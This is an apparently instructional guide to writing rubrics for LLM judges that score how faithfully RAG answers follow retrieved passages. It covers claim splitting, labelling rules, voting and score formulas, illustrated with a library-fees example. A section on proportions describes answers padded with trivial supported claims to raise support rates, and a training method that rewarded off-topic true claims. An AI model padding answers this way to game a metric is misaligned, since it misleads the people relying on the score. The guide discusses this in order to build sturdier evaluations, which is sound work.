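# Rubrics for LLM judges that score faithfulness to retrieved context

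## What a faithfulness score measures

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which writes the reply. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For example, a company's help assistant may search the company's manuals before answering. A faithfulness score measures how well the retrieved passages support the factual statements in the reply. People can check this, but they are slow and expensive, so teams often use a second language model, known as the judge.

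### How a retrieval-based system answers

Before any question arrives, software cuts the document collection into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a question comes in, a search component called the retriever uses the index to find the few passages that match it best. The system then puts the question and those passages in a language model's input, and the model writes the answer.

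Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and used a neural network to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers that the retriever could compare with a question's vector. During training, the retriever fetched the best five or ten chunks for each question, and the answering model received the question with the retrieved text attached. One advantage was that the team could update the system's information by swapping in a newer index, without retraining.

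*Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) still describes indexing, fetching and joining as the standard recipe. Early pipelines typically retrieved once per question, as *ITER* (2026) recounts. Newer systems often search more than once, and a search agent can examine the results before searching again. In either design, the retrieved context is the set of passages that the system fetched for the question and gave to the answering model.

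The answering model can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on a standard set of questions and found that when no retrieved document contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have rested on clues in the passages. Others presumably came from the model's training, and a reader could not have traced them to any document.

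A small case shows what there is to check. A public library has put its lending rules behind such a system. A member asks how long she can keep books and what it costs to return them late, and the search brings back this passage:

> Members may borrow up to 8 books for 21 days. Late returns cost 20 cents per book per day. Only members aged 16 and over pay late fees.

The answering model writes:

> You can borrow up to 8 books for 21 days. Late returns cost 20 cents per book per day, so three books returned five days late cost $3. Fees stop at $10 per book, and members under 18 pay nothing.

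The answer is fluent and specific, and a member in a hurry would probably believe all of it. The judge has to check the whole answer against the three sentences of rules.

### The judge, the rubric and the harness

For each case, the judge receives the question, the retrieved context and the answer. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes open-source monitoring software, says the context must be exactly what the system retrieved for that answer. A team that doesn't save those passages can't check the answer's faithfulness later.

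The judge receives the case and a rubric, which contains the instructions, level descriptions and examples it uses to score. Each level description defines one score, such as a 4 on a five-point scale. The judge returns a score, usually with a short reason. In many designs it also lists the answer's claims and labels each one. A claim is a single factual statement from the answer that can be checked on its own. It is supported if the context states or implies it, contradicted if the context conflicts with it, and unsupported if the context does neither.

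Microsoft's documentation page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* shows a complete example of a judge scoring what Microsoft calls groundedness, the other common name for faithfulness. The question is whether Marie Curie was born in Paris. The context gives her date of birth and her birthplace, Warsaw, and the answer is that she was born in Warsaw. The judge returns a score of 5, a few sentences of explanation and a "pass", because the score is above the threshold of 3.

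The harness is the software that loads the data, builds the prompts, calls the judge, reads its replies and computes the scores. Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation harness in much the same way and distinguishes it from an agent harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Langfuse advises teams to split the work by having the judge label the claims and leaving the counting to code.

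### Faithfulness, correctness, completeness and relevance

Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved context supports an answer's factual claims. It differs from correctness, which is whether the answer is true. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) note in *RAGVUE* that a response may be true without support from its sources, or may rest entirely on evidence that is outdated or wrong, so a supported claim can be false.

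Completeness is whether the answer includes everything the question asks for. "You can keep books for 21 days" would be faithful to the library's rules, but it leaves out the late fee. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question at all. "The library lends up to 8 books at a time" is also faithful, but it doesn't address a question about due dates and fees.

Microsoft distinguishes groundedness, which concerns precision (whether the answer contains anything the context does not support), from completeness, which concerns recall (whether the answer leaves out anything it needed). AWS's Amazon Bedrock documentation, *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance*, also lists correctness, completeness and faithfulness as separate metrics, along with others for retrieval alone.

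In practice, faithfulness is sometimes confused with relevance or truthfulness. On Microsoft's page, a low groundedness score can also mean that the response is irrelevant to the question. In the Marie Curie case, the judge's explanation for a high groundedness score describes the answer as complete and relevant. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, measures the share of claims that the context supports but describes this as a test of whether the model is truthful, which that share can't show. Anyone comparing scores from two tools should read the instructions given to each judge, because the label alone doesn't show what the judge assessed.

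### Why teams measure it

Faithfulness is practical to measure because it needs no reference answer, meaning a known good answer to compare with the system's. Tests of correctness usually need someone to write one for every question. A faithfulness judge uses the retrieved context and the system's answer, which exist for every request, so a team can score questions that nobody anticipated, including those from real users. Langfuse estimates that judging 5 to 10 percent of live traffic is typically enough to see a trend.

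Scoring faithfulness with a model is also much cheaper than hiring a person to do it. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, fact by fact. Checking each biography cost about $4, so having people check the 6,500 texts they later scored automatically would have cost about $26,000.

Teams also use faithfulness to find out which part of the system went wrong. The search may have missed the right passage, or the answering model may have had the passage and misused it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these errors by whether the context held enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Models at the time still answered a fair share of questions wrongly when the context was sufficient, and better search cannot fix those errors. When the context was insufficient,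 the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a more recent test of commercial products, reports the same problem with misused context. In a third of one vendor system's failures in a pilot run, the system declined or answered wrongly even though the right answer was in the retrieved context.

A shop's AI assistant might quote the wrong refund period for several reasons. If the retrieved policy gave the right period, the answering model is at fault, and the faithfulness score will be low. If the search returned last year's policy and the model repeated it accurately, the score will be high, and the fault lies with the search or the documents. If the search found nothing about refunds and the model supplied a figure anyway, the score will be low, but it won't show how much the search and the model each contributed to the error.

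Faithfulness only partly separates retrieval faults from generation faults, though it is often said to do so fully. It needs a measure of retrieval beside it, which is how *ragR* (2026), an evaluation package for the R programming language, presents it. A list of the unsupported claims also helps, since someone can check each one against the context to see whether the fact was there.

### Origins and formula

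The idea of checking an answer only against its sources predates LLM judges. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) sets out a standard for human annotators called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Its core test is whether an ordinary hearer, given a source P and a statement s, would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". Simple inference is allowed. For example, a passage that dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and his first solo album to November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age.

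The annotators first saw the output without its source and marked whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to excuse unclear sentences. Then they saw the source and answered yes or no to whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. A single unsupported detail made the answer no. Rashkin and colleagues chose not to judge whether statements were true in any absolute sense, and left the quality of the source to other measures. Faithfulness scores still measure only whether the source supports the output.

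A single verdict on the whole output is simple to give, but it doesn't distinguish one error from ten. Min and colleagues illustrated this with two biographies. Wikipedia supported 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other, but both would have scored zero under the strictest earlier definitions. They proposed breaking a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then reporting the percentage that a chosen source supports.

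Later in 2023 a similar ratio reached RAG systems. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, took the retrieved context as the source and had a language model do all the work. (The name, often written RAGAS, is short for Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment.) A first prompt has the model turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt supplies the context and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no on each. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model found supported. This is the support rate:

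> support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

The score runs from 0 to 1. The project's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birthday as 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context supports only the first of these two claims, so the score is 0.5. The context contradicts the date, but the score would also be 0.5 if the context had not mentioned a date.

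Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages about recent events. For each question, they had ChatGPT write one answer from the page and another without it, and two annotators chose the more faithful of the pair. Ragas made the same choice 95% of the time. Asking the model directly for a score from 0 to 10 matched the annotators 72% of the time, with ties broken at random. These comparisons were much easier than ranking two answers that both used the page and differ in one detail, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without the page.

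The formula became popular anyway. It now appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a recent version of the Ragas software in all its experiments, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

The formula specifies the arithmetic, but the verdicts come from the judge. Judges differ, and the same judge may change over time. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers, including Ragas, on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the checker. A support rate therefore means little unless the judge is named. The highest figure was not the most accurate, because most of the rise came from strict checkers rejecting citations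 that did support their claims.

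## Splitting the answer into claims and labelling each one

The support rate is based on a count of claims, so the judge first needs a list of them. A model, often the judge itself, extracts the claims from the answer, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops anything that isn't a factual claim. For each claim, the judge then finds the relevant passage, chooses a label and quotes the evidence. Mistakes in the early steps are easy to overlook because the score doesn't show whether the extractor missed a claim.

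### Extracting the claims

One sentence can contain several claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of answers about local areas, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit". The claims about density, population and transit may each be right or wrong, so the sentence needs three labels.

It is hard to say where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim per state, but an extractor could also produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label summaries, a model using Min and colleagues' splitting prompt produced about five claims per sentence.

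Splitting an answer very finely can raise its support rate by adding trivial claims that the context supports. In the library answer, "You can borrow up to 8 books for 21 days" contains two claims. An extractor could turn them into five by adding that members may borrow books, that there is a limit and that there is a loan period. The same answer would then have seven supported claims out of nine instead of four out of six, which raises its support rate from 67% to 78%.

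Combining several facts into one claim can make the score too low or too high. *TriQua* (2026) describes how an answer can lose credit for the correct parts of a claim because one detail, such as a year, is wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which the checking model accepted a multi-part claim on evidence for only part of it.

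A practical rule is to split a statement only where its parts could receive different labels. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval*, annotators separate figures from interpretations of them and split lists into items, but they keep the description of a mix whole, such as a street's "blend of shops and cafés".

Models also differ in how many claims they extract. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the average number of claims per article ranged from about 14 with Gemma-27b to about 22 with GPT-4o. A team comparing two answering systems should therefore use the same extractor for both.

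An extractor may also correct an error as it copies a claim. If it changed the library answer's "under 18" to "under 16", the judge would mark the claim as supported and miss the mistake. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to copy each claim as written, even if it looks wrong, and to use no outside knowledge. Hiding the retrieved context during extraction also helps, because it gives the model less to correct from. The paper's prompt also caps the list at ten claims, so a long answer could lose some.

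Good models make few errors when they copy claims from a response. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three. The check did not cover whether the claims were the right size, and wrongly sized claims cause much of the trouble.

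Weaker models can fail badly at extracting claims. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) call claim extraction a solved step in *MedRAGChecker*, their system for checking medical answers. But they left one small medical model out of their main comparison because it extracted only 1.19 claims per answer, while the others extracted three to five. An answer with a single claim can only have a support rate of 0 or 1.

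### Making each claim readable alone

A claim may lose its subject or date when it is separated from the surrounding text. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model split each sentence, then replace pronouns and incomplete names, restore missing times, causes and comparisons, and add any background the claim assumes. Finally, the model checks that someone could verify the result objectively. In the library answer, "members under 18 pay nothing" has to become "members under 18 pay no late fees", because the judge might otherwise take it to cover every library charge.

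Some claims make sense on their own but lack context that could change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, which says that John Smith's support for government regulations clashes with the host's views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear by itself, but Smith may oppose regulation in other fields, and a fact-checker who found evidence of that could wrongly reject the claim. They therefore propose testing a rewritten claim by adding the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes.

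They had in mind systems that search for new evidence for every claim. A faithfulness judge works from a fixed set of passages, so it has fewer chances to use the wrong evidence. It can still do so when those passages cover several people, products or years. If the search had returned both the library's 2025 and 2026 rules, the claim "late returns cost 20 cents" would need to include the year.

The rewriting can introduce errors, because the model may guess. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on what an ambiguous sentence means. If they would not, it leaves out the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids false verdicts, but in a faithfulness score it would also reward vague answers, because their worst sentences would not be counted. A harness that uses such a rule should report how many sentences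 it excluded. Claimify also puts brackets around words it inferred from the question or the surrounding text, so a reviewer can see what the model added.

### Dropping what is not a factual claim

Greetings, questions and phrases like "here is a summary" contain no claims for the judge to check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed filter for removing them in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions, gave them sections of medical guidelines to answer from, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A filtering model then removed background remarks, transitions, sentence fragments and refusals. They told it to lean toward keeping a complete statement when it was unclear whether the statement needed a source.

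People don't always agree on what counts as a factual claim. Three annotators working with Metropolitansky and Larson marked which sentences in a set of chatbot answers contained one. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in a practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rubric should therefore include examples of what counts as a factual claim and what doesn't.

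The filter should remove only statements that no one could check. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts the criticism that SAFE, an earlier fact-checking method, removed many verifiable claims because it also tested them for relevance. This would be a serious fault when scoring faithfulness, because an invented fact is still invented even if it has little to do with the question.

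Advice often contains a claim. "Try to return your books early" contains nothing to check, but "renew online to avoid the fee" implies that the library offers online renewal and that renewing prevents a fee. The judge should label those two facts and ignore the encouragement. When the documents give advice, as medical guidelines do, a recommendation in the answer is also a claim, and the judge should check that the source recommends it. Zhang and colleagues count recommendations as claims.

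Zhang and colleagues exclude refusals such as "I don't have that information", although Ragas can count them as unsupported claims. Excluding them is better for scoring faithfulness, because the system has stated nothing about the subject. If an answer contains only a refusal, it has no claims and so no support rate, and the harness should record the rate as missing instead of as 0 or 1.

"The library doesn't allow renewals" states a rule, so a passage that never mentions renewals doesn't support it. "The rules don't give a late fee" is also a claim, but about the passage, which contradicts it by giving a fee. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call this kind of error evidence neglect in *GRACE*, a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning from supplied documents.

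### Finding the evidence and choosing a label

The judge should find the relevant passage before it labels a claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting a claim helps only if the checker has the right evidence for each part, and can otherwise make verdicts worse. If the rubric requires a quotation with each label, readers can easily see whether the judge had the right passage.

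A judge can go wrong even when it has the right passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system built on a small open model. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. In 33 of those cases, the judge had the complete evidence. It reached no verdict in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the software's consistency rules overturned.

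In one of their cases, the judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict field read "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, the software changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. When the reasoning and the label conflict, a harness would do better to query the judge again or send the case to a person than to silently change the label to unsupported.

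Zhang and colleagues give their claim-support judge an unusually complete set of rules. The judge receives the question, one sentence from the answer and the quotations attached to that sentence. Its main instructions are these:

- The quotation is the only source of support, and the judge may not use outside knowledge.
- The question is context and never evidence. The judge may use it to work out whom or what the claim is about.
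- Contradiction takes precedence. If the quotation conflicts with one point in the claim, the whole claim is contradicted, whatever else the quotation supports.
- If the judge truly cannot decide between two labels, it chooses the one that gives the claim less credit. This applies only to real ties and is not a reason to be harsh in general.

The judge writes its reasoning, copies the supporting words from the quotation, and then gives a verdict. Two of the authors labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them.

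These rules also work for a faithfulness judge if "the retrieved context" replaces "the quotation", but the scores do not carry over. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. When a judge searched everything the model had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete quoting, which a faithfulness score would not penalise.

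Zhang and colleagues use a fourth label, "partially supported", because they judge whole sentences. In one example, an answer recommends low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gives only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. If the extractor splits the sentence first, the starting week is labelled unsupported and the other claims are labelled supported. Splitting matters more for longer sentences. For Claude Opus 5, quotations fully supported 59% of sentences under 25 words and only 28% of those with 35 words or more.

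The judge's quotations also need checking, since models misquote. In the same study, only 69% of the quotations written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, passed the check against the source. Code can search the context for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation. A quotation that fails this search should not count as evidence, and one that passes may still not support the claim.

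### How much inference to allow

In most difficult cases, the label depends on how far the judge may go beyond the context's exact wording. RAGVUE, by Murugaraj and colleagues, is strict and credits only what the context explicitly supports. Names, places, organisations and dates must match exactly, though the answer may paraphrase the rest. It counts a partly supported claim as hallucinated.

*When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) uses a more permissive rubric for systems that store facts about a user for later conversations. Its judge accepts a conclusion that an ordinary reader would draw from converging evidence, usually at least two independent signals. A single weak signal or mere plausibility is not enough. For example, if someone's posts describe several hikes and a search for new boots, they would support "enjoys hiking", which a judge that required explicit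 support would probably reject. They would not support "believes in protecting nature", because activities alone don't establish a belief.

Judges can disagree more when a claim leaves more room for inference. Owolabi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge the same assertions. Gemini labelled 84% of the assertions about values and beliefs as supported, while GPT-5 labelled 62%. For all other assertions, the two models' rates differed by less than one percentage point.

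For answers about fees, deadlines or doses, a sensible middle position is to accept claims that must follow from the context but not those that are only likely. Pham and colleagues define faithfulness along these lines, accepting a step if the documents state it or if it follows validly from facts in different passages or from a rule in the text. Rashkin and colleagues' example of George Harrison's age passes this test, but the hiking conclusion fails even if it is reasonable.

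### Rules for the hard cases

When an answer paraphrases the context, the judge should compare meanings. "You can keep books for three weeks" is supported by a 21-day limit. But small words can change the meaning. For example, "at least 8 books" contradicts "up to 8 books". Loose quantities are acceptable if they fit the figure in the source. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval*, "several bakeries" fairly summarised the recorded number, but "over 90 restaurants" was false because the source recorded 79.

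A calculated figure is supported if its inputs come from the context, or from details the user gave about their own case, and the calculation is right. The judge should write out the calculation. If the result is wrong, the claim is contradicted, because the context implies a different number.

The judge may combine two or more passages to support a claim, but the context must contain every link. Pavlíček and colleagues use the made-up claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as a town called Alder, and a third places Alder in France. Without the third passage, the claim is unsupported. If the town were Lyon, the judge might well fill that gap from its training. Asking the judge for a quotation for each link makes the gap visible.

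If a claim is partly supported, the judge should split it. If the claim can't be split, the judge should label it contradicted if the context contradicts any part of it, or otherwise unsupported if any part is missing from the context. The rubric has to state these rules because judges tend to be generous. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that even leading models sometimes treated fragments of evidence as if they met a whole requirement. They also found judges demanding things that the requirement never mentioned.

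*Overstated certainty.* Zhang and colleagues distinguish three forms of overstatement. An answer may strengthen a recommendation ("may consider" becomes "should"), widen a group (some patients become all patients), or turn an association into a cause. Their judge normally labels such claims partially supported. In a scheme with only three labels, they are unsupported unless the context rules out the stronger version. If the library's rules said that staff may waive a fee, "staff will waive the fee" would be unsupported. Additions were much more common than overstatements. Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 added something that the quotation did not mention.

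Some facts appear only in the question. The judge can accept what users say about their own situation, but not what they say about something the documents should settle. If a user writes, "My three books are five days late. What do I owe?", the answer can take those details as given, and the judge shouldn't mark it down because the library's rules don't mention them. But if a user asks how long it takes to reach the $10 limit, and the rules don't mention such a limit, an answer that confirms it makes an unsupported claim.

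### The library answer with its labels

Under these rules, the library answer contains six claims.

| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members can borrow up to 8 books. | Supported | "up to 8 books" |
| The loan lasts 21 days. | Supported | "for 21 days" |
| Late returns cost 20 cents per book per day. | Supported | "20 cents per book per day" |
| Three books returned five days late cost $3. | Supported | 3 books × 5 days × $0.20 = $3.00 |
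| Late fees stop at $10 per book. | Unsupported | None |
| Members under 18 pay no late fees. | Contradicted | "Only members aged 16 and over pay late fees" |

The right label for the $10 limit is "unsupported", because the passage neither states nor rules out a limit. A judge might wrongly accept the limit because it sounds normal. A strict judge might make the opposite mistake and label it "contradicted", on the grounds that a daily charge with no stated end keeps growing.

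The last claim is true of members under 16 but false of those aged 16 or 17. Contradiction takes precedence, so the correct part gets no credit. This label assumes that "only members aged 16 and over pay" means all of them pay. An ordinary reader would understand it that way, though the words don't strictly say so, and Rashkin and colleagues make the ordinary reader's understanding the standard for human annotators.

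### One call, one call per claim, or batches

A team can ask for all the labels at once or claim by claim. RAGVUE extracts and labels the claims in a single call. Zhang and colleagues make three separate calls for each claim and take the majority verdict. Their approach would take 19 calls for the library answer, including one to extract the claims.

The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from RUVerBench, Peng and colleagues' benchmark. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an AI system's output with one written requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. Some outputs are research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and others are records of coding sessions averaging about 49,400. A judge's score is the average of its accuracy on requirements that the output met and its accuracy on those it didn't.

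Peng and colleagues tested several judges on a fifth of the items, varying the number of requirements in each call. On the research reports, grouping requirements changed the scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, with no steady decline as the groups grew. Scores fell much more on the coding sessions, where Kimi K2.6 lost about 20 points and GLM-5.1 about 35 with five requirements per call. A few retrieved passages are usually much closer in length to the reports than to the coding sessions, so small batches may lower a faithfulness judge's scores only slightly. But RUVerBench doesn't test claims against retrieved passages, so a team should try batching on its own labelled cases first.

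Using more judge calls does not always improve accuracy. In GRACE, Pham and colleagues had models find unfaithful steps in a chain of reasoning, either all at once or one step at a time. They scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 when it labelled all the steps together and 67.3 when it labelled them one at a time. Qwen3.5-27B scored one point higher when it labelled them one at a time.

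A reasonable starting point is to extract the claims in one call and label them all in a second. This lets the extraction call leave out the retrieved context, which a single combined call would have to include. Separate labelling calls for each claim are worth the extra money if they prove more accurate on labelled examples, or if the context is very long.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the number of calls. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding sessions rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. Scores on the research reports changed by four points or less. Telling a judge to be strict may therefore make it worse. Describing the kinds of error to look for helped more consistently in GRACE, improving the two models tested by about six and nine points.

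Repeated votes help with random variation. Owolabi and colleagues found that rescoring identical inputs changed 4.71% of the verdicts, even with the judge's randomness setting at zero. In RUVerBench, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. The gain from five votes was at most about one point on the research reports and about four on the coding sessions.

The arithmetic explains why the gains run out. If a judge labels a particular claim correctly with probability p, a majority of three independent votes is correct with this probability:

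> p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Voting raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, voting reinforces its usual mistake and lowers its accuracy to about 35%. Peng and colleagues saw this drop with GPT-OSS-120B on the coding sessions. The model was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

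Using a different model may help more with such mistakes. On the research reports, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on average, although their overall scores were similar. A person who reviewed the claims on which two models disagree would catch many errors that repeated votes from either model would miss.

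## Writing the five levels

Once every claim has a label, the rubric has to turn the labels into a score from 1 to 5. It can define each score by how much of the answer the context supports, by the kinds of mistake in the answer, or by cut-offs on the support rate. Three published judges each use a different one of these methods, and they do not all give the library answer the same score.

### Three published rubrics

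AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* gives the full prompt for Amazon Bedrock's faithfulness judge. The judge receives the passages and the answer, but not the question. It must assess how much of the answer's information is in the passages or can be inferred from them by common sense, and it must ignore missing information, untrue statements and bad grammar. It writes an explanation, then picks one of five phrases for how much of the information is present in the context: none, some, approximately half, most or all. Bedrock converts the phrases to the numbers 0 to 4 and normalises them for its reports.

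Describing each level with a phrase spares the judge from guessing what a 3 means, but these phrases cover wide ranges. "Most" fits an answer with one invented fact in twenty as well as one with eight in twenty. An invented detail counts the same as one the context contradicts. The prompt also doesn't ask for a list of claims, so the judge has to decide what to count.

Microsoft's evaluator for .NET defines the levels by kind of fault. Its source file, *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, contains two sets of levels. The evaluator uses one set if it finds the user's question in the conversation and the other if it doesn't.

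| Score | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the context | Unrelated to the question or the context |
| 2 | Contradicts or misrepresents the context | On the right topic, but doesn't answer the question |
| 3 | Accurate, but adds unsupported details | Tries to answer, but includes incorrect information |
| 4 | Leaves out essential details | Correct, but incomplete |
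| 5 | Fully grounded and complete | Fully correct and complete |

Both sets mix completeness into the top levels, and the same number can mean different things in each. In one of Microsoft's examples, a festival starts on June 5th with international musicians according to the context, but on July 5th with local artists according to the answer. Microsoft uses this answer to illustrate a 3 in the version with the question. In the version without the question, it is a 2 because it contradicts the context. A team's scores could therefore rise when it starts passing the question to the evaluator, even if its answers haven't changed.

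The third design is a formula. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, present a family of language models for finance and include the prompt for the judge that checked them for invented facts. The judge splits the answer into claims of at most 120 characters and labels each one supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. It then works out the support rate and converts it to a level:

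| Support rate | Level |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 5 |
| Above 0.75 | 4 |
| Above 0.50 | 3 |
| Above 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.30 or below | 1 |

The word "above" in the table means that an answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets a 4. In a companion prompt that compares answers with a reference answer, Caillaut and colleagues use the same cut-offs but include the boundary, so nine out of ten gets a 5. Short answers also can't reach every level. An answer with four claims can't get a 4, because the possible rates of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 give levels 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. An answer with ten claims needs all of them supported to get a 5, while an answer with eleven can have one unsupported claim and still get a 5.

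The result is named a "factuality score" in the prompt, although the judge checks the claims only against the retrieved documents. In their published results, Caillaut and colleagues report a plain fraction instead of the levels, and they count ambiguous claims as supported.

### Scoring the library answer

The library answer has four supported claims, one contradicted claim and one unsupported claim.

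| Rubric | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3 or 2, out of 4 | "Most" and "approximately half" both fit |
| Microsoft, without the question | 2 or 3, out of 5 | The answer contradicts the context and also adds to it |
| Microsoft, with the question | 3, out of 5 | It answers, but with incorrect information |
| Caillaut and colleagues | 3, out of 5 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |

Under Bedrock's rubric, four claims out of six is a majority, so "most" is a fair description. But the $3 total doesn't appear in the passage. A judge that looked for that figure instead of checking the multiplication would find only three of the six claims in the context and choose "approximately half".

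Microsoft's version without the question has a different problem. The claim about members under 18 fits level 2 and the invented limit fits level 3, but the prompt doesn't specify which fault takes precedence when an answer has both, as answers often do. Two careful judges could follow either rubric exactly and still differ by a level, and a better judge model would not fix that.

The formula gives one result once the labels are settled, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it also has faults.

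### What a proportion hides

Trivial claims can come from the answering model as well as from an extractor that splits too finely. Suppose the model had opened its reply to the library member with two more sentences: "The library lends books to its members for a limited time. It charges for late returns, and the charge grows each day." These add four supported claims, which raises the support rate from 4/6 to 8/10 (0.80) and the level from 3 to 4, even though the member learns nothing new and both errors remain.

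Padding like this is common in long answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares a small language model with five versions given extra training meant to make them more accurate. It scores their long answers by the share of claims that web searches support. When the researchers stopped giving credit for claims that a filter marked as irrelevant or repeated, the scores of the models that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because a manual check found that the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed. One of the training methods encouraged padding by giving higher rewards for more true but off-topic claims.

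The other fault is more dangerous. A 20-claim answer about a medicine might repeat the leaflet correctly in 19 claims but give the maximum dose as eight tablets a day instead of the leaflet's four. Its support rate would be 19/20, or 0.95, and it would get a 5.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much such errors lower a score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions with a paragraph each, then falsify the most important fact in every answer. For questions with a single right answer, such as the number of planets, the average share of supported facts fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. These answers contained about 22 facts on average, so one false fact lowers the score by four to five points, however important it is.

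Very short answers have the opposite problem, because each label counts for so much. Caillaut and colleagues describe a question about a company's cash flow. The retrieved document contained two figures but didn't label them by year. One model replied with just the first figure, and the judge gave it a faithfulness score of 0.20. Another gave the second figure in a full sentence and got 1.00. Both figures came from the document, so both answers should have received the same score. Under the team's formula, a score of 0.20 requires at least five claims, so the judge had apparently found five or more in a single number.

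### Caps, weights and counts

A cap deals with the medicine answer. If the context contradicts any claim, the score can't go above a set level, whatever the support rate. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of evaluating long answers to clinical questions, uses a harsh version in one of its analyses, where a single incorrect sentence reduces the whole passage's correctness to 0. A cap at 2 is milder and leaves room below it for answers that get nothing right. Under that cap, the medicine and library answers both score 2, and padding can't raise either score.

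The drawback is that one mistaken label can now ruin a good answer's score. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of supported claims as contradicted, and makes these mistakes independently. The chance of at least one in an answer with n claims is:

> 1 − 0.99ⁿ

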